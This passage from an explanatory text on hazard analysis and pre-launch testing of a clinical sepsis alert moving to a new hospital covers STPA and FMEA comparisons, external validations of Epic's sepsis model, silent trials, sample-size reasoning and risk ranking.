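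The formula gives 22 × 21 ÷ 13, or about 36 hazards, so the two analysts would have missed six. But the team's table pairs those 13 FMEA hazards with only 11 from the STPA, because two of the STPA entries were broad enough to match two FMEA entries each. If we merge each of those FMEA pairs, the FMEA list shrinks to 19 with 11 in common, and the estimated total rises to 38, with eight missed. The difference comes entirely from how the analysts worded their entries.

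Neither list contained a hazard that the team classed as human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system may not involve much human input. But manual braking switches off the automatic system for that situation, so a startled driver who brakes too gently might cancel the stronger automatic braking. Each analyst worked alone from the same patents and articles, so it is at least as plausible that they overlooked the same hazards.

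In the study, STPA had little advantage over FMEA in the number of hazards found, but it produced more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing signals. Two of the hazards found only by STPA involved interactions between components, while none of those found only by FMEA did. This fits what STPA's supporters claim, but two hazards are very few, and a different person used each method. The second analyst might have found the same two with STPA, or with no formal method at all. Sulaman and colleagues cite the safety researcher Felix Redmill's warning that different analysts who start with the same information will very probably reach different results.

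### Nine student reports

A controlled experiment can separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst a little better. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software for a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once each, on a different system each time, so no method always had the best students or the easiest system. The students had two hours of training in each method before using it.

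The researchers counted software safety requirements, which are rules such as "the door must stay closed while the train is moving". They also sorted them into types, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs. These are the averages:

| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
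| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The differences in the first row were statistically significant, but each average rests on only three reports. The denominator is everything the three groups reported, so a requirement that all of them missed doesn't lower any group's share. The three shares also add up to exactly 100%. If two groups had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it only once in the total, the sum would be higher. Either no two groups ever found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the total includes duplicates. If it includes duplicates, the row compares only the lengths of the groups' lists and can't be used to estimate how many requirements are missing.

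The second row is harder to inflate with a long list, and STPA was only slightly ahead of FMEA there. Even that lead may partly reflect the scoring, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took some of their types from a classification by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. The clearest result is that fault trees did worst, perhaps partly because an analyst needs a known hazard to start drawing one.

STPA was also the slowest method, although its users reported about 10% more requirements per minute than the FMEA users. Each task had a two-hour limit and the STPA groups took 116 minutes on average, so they may have stopped because they ran out of time. But Leveson and Thomas report that STPA required far fewer resources than traditional methods. Both findings could be true, because an FMEA of a large system has to work through every component, while an STPA team can stop refining a cause once it has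 found an effective remedy. The students' systems were small enough that this difference didn't matter much.

The experiment compares methods but provides almost no evidence of how much the results depend on the analysts, because no two groups applied the same method to the same system. To measure that, two teams would have to do the same analysis, such as a HAZOP of the same alert. If their lists differed as much as the FMEA and STPA lists for the car did, Hospital B would gain more from choosing the right participants than from choosing the right method.

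Another reason these two studies carry over poorly to a move between hospitals is that the analysts in both worked from a written description of the system. The studies therefore measure how well people can identify hazards from a description, but the late data entry at Hospital B wouldn't be in the alert's manual.

### Official analyses and later incidents

Some researchers have instead compared a new analysis with one experts had already completed, and Sulaman and colleagues describe two of these comparisons. One team applied STPA to a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, and found 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analyses. Another team applied it to a Japanese cargo spacecraft and reported finding every cause in the official fault trees, plus others involving software and system design.

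These results are more impressive than a student exercise because they come from real systems that experts had studied carefully. They also show that an expert list may not be the full list, since the official documents for the aircraft procedure were evidently incomplete. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who had created or helped develop STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with FMEA and similar methods. The later analysts could also benefit from hindsight. A second analysis of a finished system would probably find something new whatever method it used, so a fair test would also give a second team equal time with the old method.

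Incidents are a better yardstick in one respect, because the hazards were indisputably real. The best-known example is a pilot at Google, which Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. The defects they found suggested that an analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a very good result for two people working part-time, but it isn't a detection rate, because the summary doesn't say how many incidents the analysis would not have prevented.

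*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) reports that Google's engineers have since found hundreds of scenarios, with each analysis taking weeks of an engineer's time. Its main example is a program that reduces a service's share of computing resources when the service isn't using all of it. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low. It worked as designed and scheduled a large cut. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but it never notified anyone. The cut then caused a serious outage.

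Engineers had worked hard on the calculation that decided each cut but paid less attention to the measurements it relied on. Falzone and Sloss say this is common in the systems they analyse. The case closely resembles the sepsis alert, whose developer measured the model's accuracy but not the age of the readings. It shows that STPA can explain this kind of failure, but it is weaker evidence that STPA predicts such failures, because the article doesn't make clear whether anyone analysed the program before the outage. Falzone and Sloss say they have anticipated similar problems in many other systems, but they don't count the outages they failed to anticipate.

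Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because once engineers fix a hazard, nobody can observe whether it would have caused an accident. Google has trained its staff in STPA since 2021, starting with a class of 40, which at least suggests that the company thinks the effort is worthwhile.

A stricter check is possible if Hospital A has used the alert for a few years and kept incident reports. A team that hasn't read the reports could do a HAZOP of the alert at Hospital A, using only what the staff knew before the launch, and then compare its findings with the reports. If the reports describe 12 kinds of problem and the team anticipated nine, it caught 75% of them. With so few problems, the team's true rate could plausibly be between just under half and about nine-tenths. The three misses may be more useful than the percentage. If all three happened at night, for example, the team should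 talk to more night staff before starting on Hospital B. The check can't cover problems that nobody at Hospital A noticed or reported, or those that only Hospital B would have.

### What language models add

A language model can produce a long list of hazards quickly. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to follow the steps of STPA for a chatbot that recommends walking trails. They identified 20 groups of people the chatbot might affect, 145 losses they might suffer, and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then helped merge similar hazards, under human supervision, until 50 were left.

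The breadth is useful because a developer might think of users and overlook the businesses near a trail or the people who maintain it. The researchers say that without this kind of systematic search they would not have anticipated many of the hazards, such as the chatbot recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. They don't compare the model with a human team that followed the same steps, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the model and how much from STPA.

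The drop from 1,159 to 50 shows that the length of such a list means little. On average, the merging turned 23 entries into one, and it may have gone too far in places. The entry about sensitive areas and dangerous conditions combines damage to wildlife with danger to walkers, which need different remedies. Another entry, the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring performance and feedback, is a missing safeguard rather than a hazard. The researchers describe the potential harms as ranging from minor and far-fetched to worth addressing, but they don't count how many fell into each group or compare the list with an independent one to see what is missing. The example shows that the process is broad and takes little effort, but it gives no rate of valid, invented or missed hazards. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may produce better lists.

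Even a better model would lack information about what happens on Hospital B's wards at night unless someone supplied it. It could list out-of-date readings as a possible hazard, since they are a familiar problem with hospital software, but it couldn't determine whether they were a minor nuisance or the most dangerous thing about the move. They might appear in a list of hundreds of entries, with serious and trivial hazards mixed together. At one minute per entry, a nurse would need more than 19 hours to review 1,159 of them.

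The researchers worry that developers will rely too heavily on the model, and that people without safety training will do a more superficial analysis. A long, well-organised table looks thorough, and a manager who sees it may decide to skip the meeting with the nurses. That would be a mistake, because the meeting is the hospital's best chance of learning something that isn't in any document.

Using a model as the second team in a capture-recapture estimate is also unwise, because entries that aren't real hazards can inflate the total. Suppose the staff find 20 hazards, the model lists 40, and 10 match. The formula gives 20 × 40 ÷ 10, or 80. If half of the model's entries aren't real hazards at Hospital B, the correct calculation is 20 × 20 ÷ 10, or 40. Testing a model against past incidents can mislead, because its training data may include accounts of them. A model that identifies a number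 overflow as a hazard on Ariane 5 was probably trained on the accident report. For a fair test, the hospital would need unpublished incidents, such as those in Hospital A's internal reports.

Even so, Hospital B can benefit somewhat from a model with little effort. The staff should write their own list first, so that the model's suggestions don't steer them. They could then give the model the table of differences between the hospitals and ask for hazards that arise only when three differences combine, since there are only ten such combinations. For each suggestion, the team can record whether it was already on the list, was new and real, or was wrong for this hospital. After a few dozen suggestions, the team will have a fair idea of whether the rest are worth reading. If nobody can judge a suggestion, the team should turn it into a question for someone on the ward, such as how old a patient's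 latest readings usually are at 5 a.m.

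## Testing in the new setting before the system acts

The analysis on paper leaves Hospital B with a list of hazards and some open questions, such as how old the readings are when the alert uses them. Tests at the hospital can answer many of these questions. It makes sense to begin with the tests that expose patients least, starting with past records and moving on to observation of the wards, simulation, a silent trial on live data, and finally a pilot in which nurses act on the alerts under supervision. The early tests are cheap, and if one goes badly, the hospital may not have to pay for the rest.

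### Past records

Hospital B can run the alert on last year's records and compare the scores with what happened to the patients. It would have about 300 sepsis cases to work with, and the test would take an analyst a few weeks.

The best-known test of this kind is of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan.

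They found an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.63. This is the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray studies. To draw the curve, an analyst tries every alert threshold and plots the sensitivity at each one against the share of patients without sepsis who set off a false alert. The area under the curve is the ranking probability described earlier. If two septic patients score 8 and 4 and two patients without sepsis score 6 and 2, the septic patient has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The calculation doesn't depend on a particular threshold or the base rate, so a hospital can't use an AUROC alone to work out how many alerts its nurses will get.

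In the Michigan data, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), but only 843 of these involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Only 183 of the 843 patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so the alert probably added little for most of the others.

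Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US government agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the change of hospital. But a hospital deciding whether to rely on the alert mainly needs to know that it misses two-thirds of cases under a definition its own doctors accept.

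Any of the hospitals using the model could have found this out quickly. Michigan had about 240 septic patients a month, so one month of data was enough to estimate a sensitivity of 33% to within six percentage points.

Records can also show whether an alert merely reflects what doctors already suspect. Researchers at the same university later tested Epic's model using only data from before septic patients received tests or treatment. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that the model's accuracy was no better than a coin toss. Hospital B can run the same check by cutting off each patient's data at the first order for a blood culture or antibiotics.

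The main weakness of this test is that stored records are tidier than live data. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured the difference for a model that predicts which hospital patients will catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection. The model ran silently for a year on 26,864 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on the previous year's records. Its predicted probabilities also became less accurate. The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, rose from 0.163 to 0.189. Most of the gap came from differences in how and when computers extracted the data, even though the silent run took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

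At Michigan, staff sometimes backdated vital signs, and live data could be up to eight hours old because nurses had until the end of a shift to enter non-urgent information. Hospital B has the same routine. This routine did little harm to the AUROC at Michigan, perhaps because the model made only one prediction a day, but a sepsis alert depends much more on fresh readings. If Hospital B's database logs when nurses entered each reading, the analyst should replay the year using those times instead of the times of measurement.

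### Observing the work

If the database doesn't log typing times, an observer on the ward can record when a nurse takes each reading and check later when it reached the record. A nurse who measures 12 patients three times a night produces 36 pairs of times, so two nights on each of two wards would give 144. If she spreads her rounds evenly over a 12-hour shift and types everything at the end, a reading will be six hours old on average when the alert receives it.

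Observation costs a few nights' wages and can reveal things that nobody thought to list. Beede and colleagues learned about the poor light and retaken photographs by visiting the Thai clinics. At Hospital B, an observer might notice that nurses phone a doctor about a low blood pressure at once but don't type it up until morning, because they have already dealt with the urgent part.

The observer can time how long nurses take to respond to existing alarms, since the hospital hasn't installed the new alert yet. If they often need 40 minutes at night, they are unlikely to meet a 30-minute limit for a new alert that is usually false. The delays she records may be shorter than usual, because people tend to be more careful when someone is watching. She is also unlikely to see rare events in four nights.

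### Simulating the listed hazards

Creating rare conditions is easier than waiting for them to occur. A laboratory might change its message format only once in two years, but testing for that change takes an hour. An engineer can enter invented patients into a training copy of the record system and try the entries in the hazard log one by one: a lactate result in the wrong unit, four hours without laboratory results, a whole night's readings arriving in five minutes, two patients who swap beds. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for stress tests of this kind before a system goes live, using inputs such as X-rays with severe distortion from metal implants.

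Testing for other hazards requires people. The hospital could give a nurse 12 simulated patients, send her an alert about one of them five minutes before the shift handover, make the doctor unavailable, and time how long that patient waits for antibiotics. This might take a dozen staff a few hours, plus a day or two of preparation.

A rehearsal can't show how often a hazard will occur, and it covers only the hazards somebody listed. Failures in a rehearsal are also more informative than successes. If a nurse who expects an alert still can't reach the patient within 30 minutes, the hospital has a serious problem, but reaching the patient in time doesn't show much about an ordinary night, when she wouldn't be expecting the alert.

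### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the finished system runs on live data in the new setting, but nobody sees or acts on its output. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that counted 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, silent trials have no standard method, so a hospital has to decide for itself what to record.

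*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out images, but only 0.50 in a silent trial from August to December 2020, where it flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger than those in the training data, and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed. Both differences could plausibly explain the drop, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

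The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.84. After the team retrained the model with the first trial's images, it reached 0.92 in a second silent trial. A hospital that had accepted the first plausible explanation might have spent months collecting images from younger children.

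Campanella and colleagues list other failures that appear only in live operation. The software may not recognise an eligible patient in time, an image may be missing, a calculation may crash, or a result may arrive too late to be useful. A silent trial can also expose a mistake in how developers chose their test patients, as *DEPLOYR* points out. Suppose the developer of the sepsis alert had excluded everyone who went home within a day. The live software can't identify those patients on arrival, so it will raise alerts for some of them, and the PPV will be lower than in the developer's tests.

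Silent evaluations of systems that predict when hospital patients will get worse have lasted between two weeks and ten months, averaging 4.4 months, according to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*. The evaluations also require engineers to connect the system to live data. Hospital B would need that connection for the launch anyway, so most of the engineering would be wasted only if the hospital decided against the alert.

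A silent trial doesn't show how nurses respond to alerts, which may matter a great deal. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of another sepsis alert, TREWS, in 6,877 septic patients at five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment for differences between patients. Clinicians were not assigned to respond quickly or slowly, so those who responded quickly may also have given better care in other ways.

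Running the system silently also creates an ethical dilemma, because the system will sometimes be right when the staff are wrong. The same dilemma arose outside medicine in a study in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). The model in that study listed 100 people at risk of homelessness, and 22 of them used homelessness services over the following year. It would have directed help to 17 people whom the existing system missed. At Hospital B, evaluators could avoid the dilemma by looking at the scores only after patients go home. This keeps the scores from influencing care and distorting the results, but it also means nobody can intervene. That is easier to defend at the start of a trial, when nobody knows whether the alerts are reliable, than near the end.

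### A supervised pilot

In a supervised pilot, nurses on one or two wards act on the alerts while somebody watches for trouble. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which deals with language models, recommends limited rollouts with careful monitoring and stopping criteria set in advance. Hospital B might stop the pilot if patients wait more than 30 minutes after three of the first ten alerts, or if an emergency goes unattended because a nurse is checking a false alert. The hospital should also track how often staff override the alerts and whether they trust them too much, as *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends at this stage.

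A ward with 1,000 admissions a year would get about ten alerts a month, two of them correct. A three-month pilot would produce about 30 response times, enough to reveal a serious delay, but only six correct alerts, far too few to show whether the system saves lives. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues that measuring the benefits and the unnecessary examinations requires a separate comparison with care that doesn't use the alert.

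The pilot is the only step in which the alert itself can harm a patient, and it is the most expensive step if it requires an extra nurse on every shift. Its results may also overstate how well the system will work in routine use. Nurses will probably respond faster with a supervisor nearby, and they may not tire of false alerts within three months. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the hospital uses those orders to identify sepsis, the alert helps create the cases it appears to have predicted. The hospital should therefore take its estimate of sensitivity from the silent trial.

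### Epic's second model at four health systems

Epic released a new version of its model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made the local adjustments. To compare them, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the septic patients it could score:

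| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Base rate among the encounters analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Septic patients without a usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

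The new model did better than the old one at every site, and this time the AUROCs were close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But the site with the highest AUROC did not have the highest PPV. MetroHealth's alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied even more. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. Michigan could not have worked out how many fewer from Emory's results and would have needed to test the threshold on its own records.

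The last row is easy to overlook. In a patient's first hour, the model needs a blood count to give a reliable score, and hospitals differ in how fast they get one. At Michigan, 30.1% of septic patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and before a blood count was available, so the researchers excluded them. If the alert catches 60% of the remaining patients, it catches about 42% of all septic patients. Doctors may well have recognised sepsis in many of the excluded patients without help, but a manager who read "60% sensitivity" would still overestimate how many patients the alert covers. An observer in the emergency department could have spotted the problem by timing blood counts for a few days.

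At Michigan's threshold, the model would flag about 50 patients a day at least once, of whom about 44 would not develop sepsis. Staff might receive several alerts for the same patient, because the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues also counted each score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to evaluate between 21 and 35 high scores to find one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the positive predictive value remained low.

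A model's measured performance can depend on whether it is evaluated per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5% when calculated from each patient's highest score before sepsis, but 0.62 and 4% when calculated from every score separately. The per-patient calculation credits the model for a high score at any point in the stay, but a nurse has to decide how to respond to the current score. Hospital B should therefore count alerts as its nurses would receive them, which it can do in a silent trial.

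The four sites couldn't run a trial with Epic's alerts switched off, because they already relied on them for patient care. As in the pilot, the alerts may therefore have influenced which patients received the cultures and antibiotics that defined sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues consider this less likely than when alerts are first introduced, because an older alert was already in place and recorded sepsis rates did not change. They did not study whether the model reduced deaths.

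### How many patients a silent trial needs

Suppose a silent trial at Hospital B includes n septic patients and the alert's true sensitivity is p. In about 95% of such trials, the measured sensitivity will be within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) of the true one. Setting this equal to an acceptable margin of error, d, and solving for n gives:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of ten percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.01, or about 62 septic patients. With a base rate of 3%, Hospital B must admit about 2,070 patients to see that many septic cases, which takes two and a half months. Hospital A would need about three weeks.

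The formula agrees well with the Epic study, which included 1,345 septic patients at Michigan and found a sensitivity of 60%. For those figures, the formula gives a margin of 2.6 percentage points, and the published range is 57% to 62%.

Sixty-two cases are enough to detect a large drop in sensitivity. If late data entry has cut sensitivity to 60%, the trial has roughly a nine in ten chance of ruling out 80%, but if sensitivity has fallen only to 70%, the chance is about four in ten. Reducing the margin to five points would take 246 cases and nearly ten months. Results for part of the day are much less certain. If a third of the cases begin at night, the trial will include about 20 night cases, and the margin for the night shift will be about 18 points.

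Comparing the alert's scores on live and stored data requires far fewer patients. The hospital can save the data that the alert received live, extract the same patients' data from the stored records a few weeks later, and run the alert on both. Any difference in the scores must come from late, missing or corrected data. The comparison uses every patient, with or without sepsis, and Hospital B admits about 190 a week, so a data delay of several hours should be obvious almost immediately.

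Finding out who had sepsis may take more work than running the software. If a doctor needs ten minutes to review a record, 2,070 records take 345 hours. Reviewing only the 250 or so patients with alerts would be quicker, but it can't reveal missed cases. Adding a random sample of the others would reveal few, because only about 12 of the remaining 1,820 would have sepsis, and a sample of 300 would contain about two. Automatic criteria like those in the Epic study take much less work, but they count only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so they leave out anyone whose sepsis nobody treated, and those patients most need an alert.

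### Failures too rare for the trial

Suppose the alert has a dangerous failure that occurs once in 10,000 admissions, or about once a year at Hospital B. The probability that it never appears in a trial of 2,070 admissions is 0.9999^2,070, or about 81%. The trial would therefore probably not show the failure even though it exists.

A clean trial does limit how common the failure can be. If its true rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n admissions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean trial is the one that makes this probability 5%:

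(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a failure never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3 in n. For 2,070 admissions, the limit is one in 690, so a failure that never occurred in the trial could still happen as often as 14 times a year. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, Hospital B would need 30,000 admissions without a failure, which would take three years.

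Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the company changed the software or moved to a new city in the meantime, someone could reasonably object that the earlier miles no longer counted.

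The rule assumes that every admission has the same independent chance of a failure, which is often false. If the laboratory changes its message format, the alert loses blood results for every patient at once. For a failure of that kind, the trial at Hospital B should be counted as 75 days rather than 2,070 admissions. The upper limit is then 3 in 75, or 4% of days, about 15 days a year. Simulating a format change for an hour gives much better evidence about how the software handles it than waiting for one to happen.

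### When evidence from the old setting counts

Suppose Hospital A has used the alert for 30,000 admissions over three years, and the alert has never shown a score under the wrong patient's name. If Hospital B adds these admissions to its own 2,070, the upper limit falls from one in 690 to about one in 10,700. The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether Hospital A's admissions count as evidence about how the alert will behave at Hospital B.

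Years of use at Hospital A count as evidence about a hazard if its cause would lie in something that is the same at both hospitals. If Hospital B receives the same version of the software and its records store names in the same way, a programming error that mixes up patients with identical surnames would have had plenty of opportunities to appear at Hospital A. But if the mix-up happens when a nurse copies readings from a handwritten list after two patients have swapped beds, years of hourly entry at Hospital A provide very little evidence about it. The hospital has to judge each hazard separately, using the table of differences. The Ariane 5 project relied on a unit's record from Ariane 4, even though the hazard depended on the rocket's trajectory, which had changed.

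A compromise is to give the old evidence less weight, for example by counting ten admissions at Hospital A as one at Hospital B. The upper limit would then be about one in 1,700. That figure depends on the choice of ten, and nothing in the data justifies ten rather than three or a hundred. The hospital should therefore check whether a different weight would change its decision.

Accuracy figures carry over poorly to new settings. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, combined results from 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 for that average. For a comparable model in a new setting, they give a range of 0.660 to 0.983, which runs from nearly useless to excellent. Most of the studies used past records, and several used the same public datasets, so performance in live use may fall outside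 even this range.

Hospital B can test how well Hospital A's evidence carries over by writing down a prediction before the silent trial starts. If sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, the system should produce about 250 alerts across 2,070 admissions and catch 50 of the 62 septic patients. A result close to this would be some reason to trust Hospital A's other evidence. Hospital B has to compare both the alerts and the cases caught with the prediction, because late data entry would barely change the number of alerts.

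## Ranking hazards, choosing remedies and checking that they work

After the analyses and tests, Hospital B has a hazard log with 25 entries and measurements for some of them. It can't deal with every hazard before the launch, so it has to decide which to tackle first, what to do about each one, and how to tell whether the remedy works.

### The severity-likelihood matrix

The usual starting point is a table with severity on one side and likelihood on the other. The team places each hazard in a cell, and the cell gives its priority. A simple version for Hospital B might look like this:

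| Worst credible harm | Less than once a year | Once a year to once a month | More than once a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or lasting injury | Medium | High | High |
| Injury that heals | Low | Medium | High |
| Lost staff time | Low | Low | Medium |

In the earlier example, late data entry added 60 missed cases a year, so it belongs in the top right-hand cell. False alerts that each take up ten minutes of a nurse's time happen 970 times a year and rank as medium. If the same alert takes the ward's only nurse away from someone very ill, it moves to the top row.

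The matrix is quick to fill in and anyone can read it, but its categories are so coarse that two and eleven deaths a year fall in the same cell. Splitting a hazard can also lower its rank. If late examinations cause 16 temporary injuries a year, half at night and half during shift handovers, late examinations rank high if logged as one hazard but medium if logged as two. The team should therefore settle the wording of the hazard log before it ranks anything.

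### The risk priority number

FMEA worksheets usually have columns for three scores from 1 to 10: severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure before it does harm. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number (RPN), and the team deals with the highest numbers first. Here are two rows with invented scores:

| Failure at Hospital B | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
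|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results stop reaching the model | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| A false alert sends a nurse to a well patient | 4 | 7 | 6 | 168 |

The two failures tie, although one could kill a patient and the other mostly wastes time. Ties are common because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products. Multiplying also treats the scores as quantities, but they only indicate order. A severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4, and one step up an occurrence scale often means several times as many events. Small disagreements about scores can also change the ranking. In the first row, raising severity from 8 to 9 adds 21 points to the product and raising occurrence from 3 to 4 adds 56, and few teams could defend either score to within one point.

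A hospital that has to fill in risk priority numbers (RPNs) can rank failures by severity first, and use the occurrence and detection scores only to order failures that could do similar harm. Where it has counts, such as "sixty more missed cases a year", it can skip the scores, because a count means the same thing to a doctor, an engineer and a manager.

### When nobody knows the likelihood

The silent trial gives Hospital B counts for common problems, but the likelihood of most other entries in the log is a guess. Staff may be too quick to rate a problem's likelihood as "low" because nobody remembers it happening. The Ariane engineers made much the same judgement about the variables they left unprotected.

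A cautious alternative is to use the highest rate the evidence allows. Even if the silent trial produced no alerts for the wrong patient, the evidence allows a rate of up to about 14 a year, so the hazard goes in the right-hand column until there is more evidence. But a team that does this for every entry will give nearly all the severe hazards the same rank, which doesn't help it choose between them.

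The next step is to check whether the likelihood would change the decision. Suppose an engineer could add the patient's date of birth and bed number to each alert in two days. The hospital would probably do this even if mix-ups happened once in ten years, so it doesn't need an estimate. A wristband scanner at every bed might be worth the money at 14 mix-ups a year but not at one in ten years, so for that remedy an estimate is worth some effort.

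Often the team can break the unknown rate into parts that staff can count. The bed manager might know that patients swap beds 400 times a year. An observer might find that one swap in 20 leads a nurse to copy readings into the wrong record. About 12% of admissions produce an alert, so the hospital could expect 400 × 0.05 × 0.12 wrong alerts, or two to three a year. This assumes the parts are independent. If patients who are getting worse swap beds more often, the true figure is higher.

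### Remedies in order of preference

Safety engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they restrict where or when the system runs, then they add an engineered guard, and they rely on people last. For the late readings at Hospital B, the options might be:

| Kind of remedy | Example | What has to go right every night |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Bedside monitors send readings straight to the record | The monitors stay connected |
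| Restrict | The alert runs only on wards where nurses enter readings every hour | Staff know which patients the alert doesn't cover |
| Guard | The screen marks a score as out of date when the readings are over two hours old | The nurse in charge sees the mark and sends someone |
| Rely on people | A notice tells nurses to type in worrying readings at once | Every nurse remembers, with 12 patients to look after |

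The remedies are ordered by how much has to go right at the moment of danger. Those that rely on less going right tend to take more time and money. The notice takes an afternoon, while the monitors might take a year and a large budget. Hospital B could put up the notice and restrict the alert now, and buy the monitors later. The order is only a rule of thumb. For example, an automatic monitor may record a nonsensical pulse when a sensor slips off a finger, an error a nurse would have noticed.

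Restriction is especially useful after a move to a new setting. It narrows the operational design domain to the conditions most like the old setting. It needs no change to the model, and the hospital can reverse it later. But it works only if a person or instrument recognises the excluded condition in time.

### The cost of a stricter threshold

Almost every remedy makes something else worse. Hospital B could reduce false alerts by raising the score at which the alert fires. Suppose this raises specificity from 90% to 95% and lowers sensitivity from 80% to 70%:

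| Per year at Hospital B | Present threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients caught | 240 | 210 |
| Septic patients missed | 60 | 90 |
| False alerts | 970 | 485 |
| PPV | 20% | 30% |

The hospital avoids 485 false alerts but misses 30 more cases of sepsis, or one for every 16 false alerts avoided. At ten minutes each, the 485 alerts would take about 81 hours of nursing time a year, and few doctors would accept 30 more missed cases to save that time.

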